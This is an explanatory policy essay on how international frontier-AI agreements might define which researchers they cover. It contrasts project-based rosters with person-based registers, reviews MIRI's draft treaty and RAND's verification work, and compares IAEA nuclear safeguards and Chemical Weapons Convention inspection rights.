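# Project-based and person-based coverage of frontier AI personnel in international agreements

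## Why would an AI agreement need to say which people it covers?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips, and most of the companies that do it are in the United States and China. Some researchers have proposed that governments limit this work by international agreement, much as treaties limit nuclear and chemical weapons. Such an agreement would need rules about chips and data centres. It may also need rules about which researchers a state must name to the other parties, whom inspectors may question, and who has to report a change of employer.

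A covered person is someone on whom an agreement places duties of this kind. Project-based coverage applies to people because they work on a declared project (a training or research effort that a state or developer has reported), and normally only while they work on it. Person-based coverage applies to people because of their expertise or past work, and the duties follow them from one employer to the next. Both names are descriptive rather than established terms, and the literature on AI agreements does not appear to contain a direct comparison of them.

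### Verification and declarations

States that distrust each other are reluctant to accept limits they cannot check. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define verification as checking that all parties follow the agreed rules. They care about it because a state that holds back while a rival secretly carries on may end up worse off than if it had never signed. The difficulty of checking can also affect what states agree to. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which were the category that required intrusive verification, according to an article in the defence-policy publication War on the Rocks.

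Verification usually starts from a declaration, which is a party's own report of what it is doing. Inspectors then have to establish that the declared work is what the developer claims and that it complies with the rules. They also have to establish that there is no undeclared work, either in data centres they already know about or in hidden ones. Looking for undeclared work seems harder, because inspectors have no report of it to check.

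Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of doing these jobs. Three rely on hardware: security features in AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record physical quantities such as power use. The other three rely on the workforce, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work. The hardware methods still need substantial research, and until it succeeds a determined state could probably get around them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology. People therefore matter even to an agreement concerned only with chips, because they can serve as witnesses to how a developer uses its chips.

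### Why counting chips is not enough

A further reason concerns the sources of AI progress, which researchers commonly divide into compute (the chips' processing power), data (what a model learns from) and algorithms (the methods that turn compute and data into a capable model). Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that if an agreement controlled only compute, progress would continue through the other two. Scher writes as an advocate, since he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, but the division into three inputs is not specific to that position.

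Compute is the easiest of these to govern because AI chips are expensive, only a few companies make the most advanced ones, and the data centres that house them are large buildings with conspicuous power supplies. An improvement in algorithms, by contrast, may consist only of an idea and some code.

These improvements add up quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the operations needed to train a model to a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. Suppose a training run needs 10,000 chips today. If everything else stayed the same, a developer could reach the same capability with about 3,300 chips after one year and about 40 after five. A rule that monitors only large clusters would then miss the run, even though nobody had broken the rule or hidden any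 chips.

Progress can also come in jumps. The same paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step. Regulators have time to lower their thresholds when the decline is steady, but a jump may give them very little warning.

This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict certain research as well as large training runs. They concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that it is unavoidable if the aim is to prevent superintelligence. Someone without that aim could accept their account of algorithmic progress and still prefer to lower the chip thresholds from time to time instead.

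It is unclear how much research would escape chip controls. Much research needs few chips, but practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Testing whether an idea works at the frontier may therefore require a bigger cluster, which is easier to find. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute limits frontier research. If the limit is severe, chip controls would also restrain most research, and an agreement would have less need to track researchers.

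Where research escapes those controls, the people doing it are among the few things left to observe, and there may not be very many of them. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable, though rough, estimate of how many people are relevant to frontier development. Counting only the technical staff of frontier companies gives thousands, while counting every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company gives tens of millions. A verification authority (the body that checks compliance) could plausibly keep track of the smaller group, but not of the larger one in any useful detail, so much depends on how an agreement defines the people it covers.

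The argument for covering people also weakens as AI systems take over AI research. Frontier companies are trying to automate their own researchers' work, and Scher thinks AI systems may do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force. AI systems are trivial to copy and considerably harder to detect than human experts. Once they are good enough, a secret project would still need chips but might need hardly any human experts, so a list of experts would be less useful for identifying who could run one.

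### What coverage could involve

Being covered by an agreement could affect a person very little or a great deal. The possibilities below run roughly from least to most intrusive, and most come from Scher, who catalogues 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on research.

- A name on a list. This could be a roster of the people working on one declared project, or a register, which is a standing list of individuals independent of any project. Scher expects that an agreement would require high-risk individuals, as well as organisations, to declare themselves to the verification authority.
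- Notice of a change of job. Scher's catalogue contains no such duty, but a register would soon go out of date without one.
- Signed statements. Several employees from different parts of an organisation would periodically attest that no banned research is active or planned. This is cheap, and Scher thinks it would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.
- Interviews with inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit.
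- Review of research. Scientists would submit their plans before starting certain work and their results before publishing them.
- Monitoring at work. Inspectors would oversee software on a researcher's work devices. In the strictest version, researchers would work in secured rooms without their personal phones or computers.

Interviews come up repeatedly in this literature because states could start them soon. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rate them as feasible within a year and suggest holding them in neutral places and guaranteeing the interviewee's safety. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective interviews would be, because that depends on how well the people involved in a violation can lie. Scher would add polygraphs as another layer of screening, but acknowledges that scientists have not established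 their reliability for that purpose.

Some measures would protect people instead of imposing duties on them. An agreement could provide secure channels for whistleblowers and promise asylum to them and their families. These protections might matter a good deal to a researcher who discovers that their own government is running a secret project.

### Two kinds of agreement

What inspectors would need to learn from these people depends on what the agreement forbids. One kind of agreement permits frontier training if the developer declares it and meets certain conditions. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test new frontier models for how much they increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying the model widely. Under such a rule, training continues and companies keep their research teams. Inspectors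 would mainly want to know whether the declarations are accurate and complete, and the staff of the declared projects are the obvious people to ask.

The other kind is a halt agreement, which bans frontier training, as MIRI's draft would do above a set amount of computing. A halt would leave no lawful frontier projects to declare. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep running their existing models, but many of the people who built them would presumably take their knowledge to other work. Inspectors would want to know whether any of them had resumed frontier training elsewhere. A roster of current projects therefore seems more useful under an agreement that permits frontier training than under a halt, although a halt agreement might still allow smaller training projects and require their declaration.

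### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

No treaty appears to require states to declare AI personnel. The United States and China have only recently begun regular talks on AI. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi Jinping visited the White House that month, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. It was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

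The US-China agenda is not close to including declarations of personnel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Experts who spoke to the US broadcaster Voice of America for *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought a mechanism for notifying incidents was possible but did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance. One of them, the technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo, said both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. If companies do not yet have to report incidents to their own governments, an international list of their researchers seems unlikely soon.

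It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The incident channel was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. The accord in that headline commits the United States and nine partners, not including China, to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, which under the accord includes knowledge.

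Donald Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use it, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. Trump also spoke in favour of minimal safeguards. When reporters asked what those would be, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. There appears to be no public confirmation of a separate November session of the dialogue. The two governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, or the session may have been delayed.

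Interest in verification is greater outside government. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP has since recommended that the US use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, an organisation that brings together Chinese and Western AI scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could allow more cooperation on cross-border risks, because each country could be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments. They propose turning broad governance goals into concrete, checkable claims, and they discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based ways of checking them. They are cautious about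 how soon this could work, because the mechanisms differ in maturity and finding arrangements that both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. The abstract does not mention personnel. Oversight could in principle include interviews with staff, but that is an inference from the word.

Anyone drafting a personnel rule would therefore be starting more or less from scratch. They would have to choose whether to cover people because they work on a declared project or because of what they know and have done, wherever they work.

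## How does each rule decide who is covered?

Both rules must specify what brings a person under the agreement, who reports them, what the report contains, what the person must then do, and what releases them. No treaty or proposal appears to set out either rule in full, so the table is a reconstruction.

| | Project-based coverage | Person-based coverage |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers coverage | Working on a declared project | Past work, present work in an adjacent field, or demonstrated skill |
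| Who reports | The developer, through its government | A government, or the person |
| What the report contains | A roster of names, roles, and dates of joining and leaving | A register entry with the person's employer, country of residence and relevant past work |
| What duties follow | Interviews about the project | Interviews about any relevant work, and notice of a change of job or country |
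| What ends coverage | Leaving the project, or the end of the project | Removal from the register |

A project-based rule can rely on personnel files, since a developer already knows who works for it. A government applying a person-based rule would have to compile a list of everyone with a given expertise, because nobody keeps one.

### The project rule

A clause for project-based coverage might read as follows. The wording is the author's own, and the 14 days are an assumption.

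> Each Party shall ensure that the developer of a declared project gives the verification authority, before training starts, a roster of everyone doing technical work on the project, and updates it within 14 days of anyone joining or leaving. People on the roster shall answer inspectors' questions about the project until they leave or the project ends.

A project-based rule is easy to apply to someone who spends a year on one training run at one company. In other cases, coverage depends on when the project is defined as beginning and ending. If that period starts too late or ends too early, people who contributed will be missing from the roster even when the developer reports honestly.

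The European Union has had to draw a similar line for its AI Act, which places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when those duties apply. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run" (the main run, in which a model learns from a very large dataset), according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the duties continue through all later development, including changes after release. The duties fall on companies, not individual researchers, so the guidelines are only an analogy, but a useful one for testing where a roster would have gaps.

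**Early experiments.** If coverage began with the large pre-training run, it would leave out much of the preparation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of this went on the final training runs behind released models. The rest went on scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. The estimate covers one company in one year. It also concerns computing rather than staff, so we cannot infer from it what share of researchers a roster would miss.

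A trigger based on the amount of computing used would do little to cover early experiments. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require states to report any training run above 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP) before it starts. But Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in two prominent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop, or about 10²¹ FLOP of total computing, a tenth of the reporting threshold. Eight of these chips would perform that many operations in about a day and a half, on the draft's assumptions about their speed. A researcher could therefore develop an important method without taking part in a reportable run.

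A drafter could ask developers to list everyone whose earlier work went into a large training run when that run starts. Developers could only make this list after the earlier work was done, because nobody knows during a small experiment whether the result will be used in a frontier model. The list would also omit people whose experiments failed, and they may know just as much.

**Post-training.** After pre-training, developers train a model further, for example to make it follow instructions. Under the European guidelines, later work by the original provider or on its behalf belongs to the same lifecycle. Another company becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third as much computing as went into the original, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. A project rule built this way would cover the original developer's post-training staff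 but usually miss people doing similar work on the same model elsewhere.

Those people could still make a large difference. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports observed cases in which institutions quickly and materially changed what an openly available model can do, using far less than a third of its original computing.

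Scher and colleagues use fixed limits instead. By their figures, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under the European test, a second company could use almost 10²⁴ FLOP to modify it without becoming the provider of a new model. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a report at 10²² FLOP and ban modifications above 10²³. A fixed limit seems better suited to deciding whose names a state must report, because it does not become more lenient as the original model gets larger, but it would still miss small runs with large effects.

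Some engineers build software that several projects use. *LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at Meta for training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its outputs. The paper lists 14 contributors and project leads. It also acknowledges 30 members of the Llama team who build on the software and nine members of Meta's infrastructure team, with one person in both groups. It is not obvious which project an infrastructure engineer in this position belongs to. The engineer may not appear on any project's roster if rosters include only people assigned to a single project. If rosters instead include everyone whose work a project uses, the engineer may appear on all of them and remain covered for as long as the company trains models, so the project rule would have much the same effect as a person rule for that engineer.

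Teams with clearer assignments also overlap. *Olmo 3* (Bhagia, Rangapur and colleagues, 2025) credits people by their main role in building the Olmo 3 family of language models, but it lists several names under more than one heading and describes contributions as fluid across formal team boundaries.

A drafter would therefore need a test of how much involvement is enough. AI developers already use such tests to credit people in technical papers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey et al., 2024) defines a contributor as someone who worked on the model for at least a fifth of the project's runtime, and a core contributor as someone who did so for at least two thirds. *Imagen 3* (Baldridge, Bauer et al., 2024) classifies people by involvement and impact, and has a separate category for advisers. In a 15-month project, the Llama 3 test would leave out a specialist who came for ten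 weeks to rescue a failing run. The Imagen 3 test would probably include the specialist, but somebody would have to judge the specialist's impact, and the developer is likely to know most about it.

Even counts of the names on a published list can differ. Baker and colleagues count 529 contributors in the Llama 3 paper, while Scher and colleagues give 559 authors. Baker and colleagues also warn that lists for different models use inconsistent definitions and probably leave out data-centre staff, suppliers' employees and product teams. Some of these people would be well placed to notice a violation, so a list meant to give scientific credit is a poor substitute for a roster of potential witnesses.

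Work on a training run can be split between two firms. The GPT-4 Technical Report thanks Microsoft Azure for designing and managing infrastructure, and Baker and colleagues infer that Azure's staff are not among the named contributors. An agreement could require the lead developer to list everyone who works on its behalf, including people at other companies.

Two companies might train a model in stages, each using its own chips, with neither leading the project. If each counted only its own share, a run of 1.6×10²² FLOP would become two runs of 8×10²¹ FLOP, each below the draft's reporting threshold. A project rule would have to add up the computing used for each model, whichever company performed it. It would also have to specify who submits the roster, particularly when the companies are in different countries and each government might expect the other to report.

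A project-based rule also needs to define when a project ends. If a project ends with its final training run, coverage may last only a few months. If it continues for as long as the developer modifies the model, coverage may last for years, and most people will leave the roster by changing jobs. A drafter could add a tail period, which keeps people covered for a fixed time after they leave, but that already makes coverage depend partly on past work.

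### The person rule

A clause for person-based coverage might read as follows. The wording is again the author's own, and the 30 days are an assumption.

> Each Party shall keep, and share with the verification authority, a register of every resident who has carried out restricted research, works in an adjacent field, or has demonstrated the skill to carry out such research. Until the verification authority removes them, people on the register shall attend interviews and report any change of employer or country of residence within 30 days.

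"Restricted research" here means research that the agreement bans or places under monitoring. The clause contains three triggers, and a drafter could adopt one without the others.

Past work is the easiest trigger to prove, at least for people whose employers published their names. Scher and colleagues used published author and contributor lists to estimate how many people work at the leading companies, but found that Anthropic and xAI do not give enough detail. A register that relied on such lists would be more complete for some companies than for others. Someone who left a frontier company to teach mathematics would also meet this trigger for life unless the agreement set an end date. Work done before the agreement was lawful, so the agreement should state that registering people for it does not imply they did anything wrong.

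A rule based on present work in an adjacent field would cover a different group, including a doctoral student who has never trained a frontier model but uses similar methods on a smaller one. Coverage would end if the student changed fields. Like project-based coverage, this rule depends on what someone is doing now, but it does not require a declared project. It would be hard to decide what counts as adjacent. For example, two governments could reasonably disagree about whether a robotics researcher who adapts a large language model to control a machine is working near enough to frontier research.

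A trigger based on demonstrated skill would cover people whom the other triggers miss, such as an engineer at a trading firm who knows how to run very large computing clusters. It is also the hardest trigger to define. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI research lab and estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large amount of computing to build a frontier model. People inside the industry evidently think they can recognise the skill, but a legal duty should not depend on one executive's opinion. More objective evidence, such as having led a large training run, begins to overlap with the past-work trigger. A skill trigger therefore seems worth having only if a drafter can find evidence of skill that the other two triggers would miss.

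A person-based rule must also assign each person to a government, including people who move abroad. Suppose a Chinese citizen trains frontier models in California, then moves to London to work remotely for a Canadian company. China, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada could each have a claim to be the responsible state.

Citizenship changes least often, but a government has few ways to make its citizens abroad attend an interview, and some emigrants have good reason to avoid contact with the government they left. Making the employer's country responsible fails when a person is unemployed. The specimen clause uses residence, so the responsible government at least has courts and police where the person lives. Residence probably works best, provided that the state a person leaves must notify the state they enter. However, a country outside the agreement has no duty to register someone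 who moves there, and the state they left may be able to report only that they have gone.

The available proposals do not resolve this. Scher and colleagues' draft lets a researcher's "home state" oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but its list of definitions omits the term. Scher later suggested that a researcher's country of origin might oversee them, which sounds more like citizenship than residence. In the example above, that could allow a Chinese official to attend an interview in London.

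### What the MIRI draft covers

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 is probably the closest thing to a written person rule for AI. Article VIII defines the restricted research, and Article IX describes how to check that nobody is doing the prohibited part of it.

Restricted research under Article VIII falls into four categories:

- improvements to training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computing needed;
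- ways of training across scattered sites that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities, or training methods designed to get round the computing limits;
- advances in making AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general capabilities. A Research Controls division within the agreement's technical body would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. States would monitor controlled research and let the division review it, and they would have to prevent prohibited research.

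The head of the technical body could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Because Article IX identifies people by their connection to restricted research, such a change could also alter who is covered, even if no one had changed jobs or started new work.

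Article IX offers three mechanisms. The United States and China could interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas. The Research Controls division could arrange for the same researchers' employment status to be monitored. The two countries could also place auditors in selected high-risk organisations, such as those that used to do AI research or whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research.

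Interviews and employment monitoring apply to individuals. If a researcher leaves OpenAI for a bank, both can continue because of what the researcher did at OpenAI. The auditors are assigned to an organisation, so they would no longer observe the researcher who left but could observe a new recruit who had never done restricted research. An organisation could receive auditors because of its own past even if most of its researchers from that time had left.

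Article IX does not fully specify the five parts of a rule. It uses past work and adjacent work as triggers but does not mention skill as a separate one. It does not require anyone to compile a register or require researchers to report a new job, and it does not specify when monitoring ends. The three mechanisms are optional, since Scher and colleagues write that verification "could include" them. Article IX does require each state to have a domestic agency that maintains relationships with researchers in adjacent areas. That agency might be the natural choice to keep a register, although this is an inference from its other tasks.

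The provisions on chips are much more detailed. States would have to submit a register of their larger chip clusters within 120 days, including locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. They would give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the sending and receiving states would coordinate international transfers. Article IX has no equivalent rules for researchers who move. Scher and colleagues present their text as an example and leave many details to later annexes, so they may not have reached this one.

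The draft does not require a register of the people covered by its person-based trigger, or a staff list for the projects that states declare. Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, states must submit a report that includes the training code, the training data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors may request other documents, which could presumably include a staff list.

In a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article IX extends monitoring to researchers' employment status "and whereabouts". The November 2025 paper does not include whereabouts. The difference could be considerable for someone who resigns and moves abroad without taking another job. A government following the paper's wording might record only that the person is unemployed, while one following the website's could try to find out where they live, or even where they travel. The website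 version also puts an international agency in charge of the interviews and auditors, instead of the United States and China.

The website's definition of restricted research is also broader. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* includes any improvement, significant or not, to the methods used to create frontier models that would increase the models' capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, these methods include data curation and the software that divides text into units for a model to process, but not prompting (giving instructions to a finished model). The website's version also restricts all research into approaches to AI other than machine learning. Someone who once made a minor efficiency improvement could therefore count as a past restricted researcher under the website's definition but not under the paper's.

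Neither version is a negotiating text. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that its drafters are not well versed in international law and that experts would need to review the whole treaty. Small differences in wording can still extend coverage to many more people or let inspectors follow them much further, though it would be a mistake to read too much into a single word.

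### High-risk researchers and organisations

In his June 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions, Scher instead defines high-risk researchers and organisations as those relatively likely to carry out impactful restricted research. They might qualify, for example, because their legitimate work is similar to restricted research or because they have relevant expertise and resources. OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify for the second reason, even under a halt.

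Scher's later paper uses "restricted research" more narrowly than the November 2025 draft, which also applies the term to controlled research. Scher uses it only for research that an agreement bans, and treats controlled research as similar, legitimate work that can make someone high-risk. Under this definition, a scientist doing controlled research would be a lawful researcher at higher risk of doing banned research.

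The new definition is more flexible because it does not depend on a fixed list of past activities. It also includes skill, which Article IX leaves out. But applying it requires a judgement about risk, and people could disagree about the same researcher. For example, it is unclear whether a leading expert with no access to chips has the necessary "expertise and resources". With self-declaration, researchers might have to judge how dangerous their own knowledge is. An agreement would probably need more specific criteria before it could fairly penalise someone for failing to declare themselves.

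Scher's measures for individuals and organisations partly overlap. Interviews and polygraphs apply to individuals, signed statements to organisations, and research review and workplace monitoring to both. Organisations could also have to keep records and accept embedded auditors and automated review of their code. If an academic with no large laboratory met the definition, inspectors could ask to see their research plans but would have no organisation in which to station an auditor.

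Whom inspectors can interview depends on what triggers coverage. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose interviewing personnel who are working on AI development, which is close to a project rule. The November 2025 draft extends interviews to people who have stopped doing restricted research, and Scher's later paper extends them to high-risk researchers and relevant officials. A clause allowing inspectors to interview "relevant personnel" could fit any of these proposals, so researchers who had left the field would not know from that phrase whether inspectors could still interview them.

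## What do nuclear safeguards show about covering facilities rather than people?

Nuclear safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation linked to the United Nations, uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards duties apply to this material and the places that hold it. Individuals matter mainly because they work at a declared site, so inspectors rarely have to determine which researchers an agreement covers. Safeguards are therefore the most developed example of something like project-based coverage, and they have existed long enough for its limits to become clear.

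### How comprehensive safeguards work

Most states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons accept comprehensive safeguards from the IAEA. The standard terms appear in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists usually call INFCIRC/153. An agreement on these terms covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities.

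1. The state sends the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material. Mines are outside the system. Full coverage begins once material is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich (to raise the share of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction).
2. The state describes each facility, including its purpose, capacity, location and layout. The IAEA uses this to define "material balance areas", which are zones where it is possible to measure everything that enters or leaves.
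3. The operator keeps records for each area, and the state reports any change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened.
4. The operator periodically measures what is actually there. Inspectors examine the records and take their own measurements, and they can use cameras and seals to detect tampering between visits.
5. The IAEA compares the amount in the records with the amount measured. It reports the difference, called material unaccounted for, along with the margin of error.

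Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of material, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. Its records should show 90 kg. If the operator measures 89.6 kg, 0.4 kg is unaccounted for, and inspectors would want to know whether the gap is a measurement error, an accidental loss or a diversion.

Staff have a small part in nuclear safeguards. The state must explain which part of an organisation is responsible for accounting for nuclear material, but it does not have to list the scientists. Inspectors may not operate equipment or direct staff, so they ask the operator to do anything they need done. The terms do not list interviews among the activities allowed during an inspection. Inspectors are the only people who must be identified in detail, as the IAEA must give the state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade.

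The terms also limit how much inspectors see. On routine inspections, they have access only to agreed "strategic points" and to the records. Routine inspection of a reactor is capped at a sixth of a working year, or 50 inspector-days. These limits protect the operator's business, but they also mean that inspectors may have no right to enter some buildings.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared material at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret weapons programme. Iraqi scientists had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium and had done some of this work at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover.

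Better accounting for the declared material would not have uncovered most of this programme, because Iraq had never declared it. Iraq's safeguards agreement legally covered undeclared material too, and it allowed the IAEA to seek a special inspection if the state's information was inadequate. But inspectors needed a reason to ask, and they normally needed the state's consent to the extra access. An AI agreement that relied on developers to declare their large training projects could easily have the same weakness.

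In a case like Iraq's, person-based coverage helps only if the verification authority can independently check who works where. A register of Iraqi nuclear scientists might have helped expose the programme if inspectors had noticed that many qualified people had no plausible civilian job. But the Iraqi government would have compiled the register, and a government that concealed its enrichment plants would presumably have falsified its scientists' jobs as well.

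The IAEA took several years to adopt new standard rules. The first volume of *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) covers 1991 to 1996, and the IAEA's governing board approved the rules in May 1997.

### What the Additional Protocol added

An additional protocol is an agreement that a state accepts on top of its existing safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA, its main aim is to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), or INFCIRC/540, requires a state to describe every building on its nuclear sites and to report on its uranium mines, its exports of specialised equipment and its nuclear plans for the next ten years.

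The state must also declare certain research even if it involves no nuclear material, and these declarations are the closest nuclear equivalent to declaring an AI project. Article 2 requires the state to give the location and a general description of research related to the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorises or controls. For private research, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report work on the most sensitive technologies, such as enrichment.

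These research declarations do not name individuals. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), which states are not required to follow, ask states to describe research by programme or project. An entry gives the project's title and number, the state's connection to it, the work and its objectives, any foreign partners, and the organisation's name and address. The suggested form has no field for researchers. One sample entry, for the fictional country of Ruritania, describes a three-year university project to write software that simulates reactor fuel. It identifies the engineering school, the building, the sponsors and the completion date, but not the people writing the software.

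Article 2 has one partial exception. If the IAEA thinks that activities at an outside location may be linked to a nuclear site, it can ask the state for "the identity of the person or entity" carrying them out. The answer could be a person's name, but it may be a company's. The request still starts from a location, and a person who is named takes on no continuing duty to report.

The roster described in the previous section would therefore go further than the protocol. Drafters who want states to declare AI research projects could cite Article 2 as a precedent, but they would need a different one for naming the staff. The protocol's research declaration also does not record where researchers go after a project ends. Under the IAEA's guidelines, a project that stops during the year appears in one last annual update.

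The protocol also excludes basic research, which is hard to define. The IAEA suggests that a state should report research only if it would have a direct application if it succeeded, and that application relates to one of the listed nuclear processes. A similar test for AI would exclude someone who, with no particular system in mind, studies why neural networks learn, even if a frontier developer used the result a year later. Because many AI methods start in small experiments, this exclusion might matter more for AI than for nuclear technology.

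### Visiting places and questioning people

The protocol gives inspectors a broader right to visit places, called complementary access. They can go anywhere on a nuclear site to check for anything undeclared. They can visit other declared locations, including research laboratories, to resolve a question or an inconsistency. They can also choose any location for environmental sampling, such as wiping surfaces for traces of uranium, although a state that cannot provide access may offer a nearby location instead. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already visiting the site for another purpose.

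The protocol allows inspectors on these visits to look around, take samples, measure radiation, apply seals and examine certain records, depending on the kind of location. Interviews are again not on the list. Inspectors presumably talk to the operators who show them round, and the IAEA can ask a state to clarify anything in its declaration, but neither gives inspectors a right to question a particular scientist, let alone one who has left.

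In September 2005 the IAEA's board urged Iran to allow access to individuals, among other measures that "extend beyond the formal requirements of the Safeguards Agreement and Additional Protocol", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005). In *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, ElBaradei acknowledged that Iran was giving timely access to material and locations, as its agreements required. But he argued that two decades of concealment made it necessary to go beyond those agreements.

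The results were mixed. That autumn, Iran let inspectors interview two people who had been involved in its discussions with the network that supplied it with enrichment technology. One of them supported Iran's statement that up to ten meetings with the network's intermediaries had taken place between 1996 and 1999, which inspectors could hardly have learned by measuring uranium. On the other hand, the Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that Iran had not answered requests to interview scientists and others who had worked at a site called Lavisan-Shian. Iran had razed that site before inspectors could examine it. The people who had worked there may have been the best evidence left, and the IAEA had no right under either agreement to question them. (In Iraq, the Security Council gave inspectors explicit interview powers for their work in 2002 and 2003.)

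The ordinary rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, do give inspectors "the right to interview any facility personnel" to establish relevant facts. Representatives of the inspected state are present, which may discourage honest answers where they matter most. The state can object that a question is irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists, the question goes to the state in writing, so the employee may never answer it in person. The inspectors may record any refusal in their report.

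This right resembles the interviews under a project-based rule. It covers employees because they work at the inspected facility, so someone who resigned last month is probably not "facility personnel". Inspectors have a broader right when they investigate an alleged chemical attack. Another part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification rules then lets them interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff. These people become relevant through a specific event, so the convention needs no standing list of them. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors who have specific evidence of a violation interview former staff.

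### How far the comparison with AI holds

Safeguards can focus on facilities because nuclear material is physical, countable and necessary for every nuclear weapon. The table gives the author's own assessment of whether the things an AI agreement might cover share these properties.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Training project | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical? | Yes | Yes | Partly, through its chips and premises | No, although experts are |
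| Countable? | Yes, by weight and enrichment | Yes | Only after agreeing where one project ends and another begins | People are, but skill is not |
| Always needed? | Yes | Yes for frontier training today, but in falling numbers | Yes, but a state may not declare it | Yes so far, but particular experts are replaceable |

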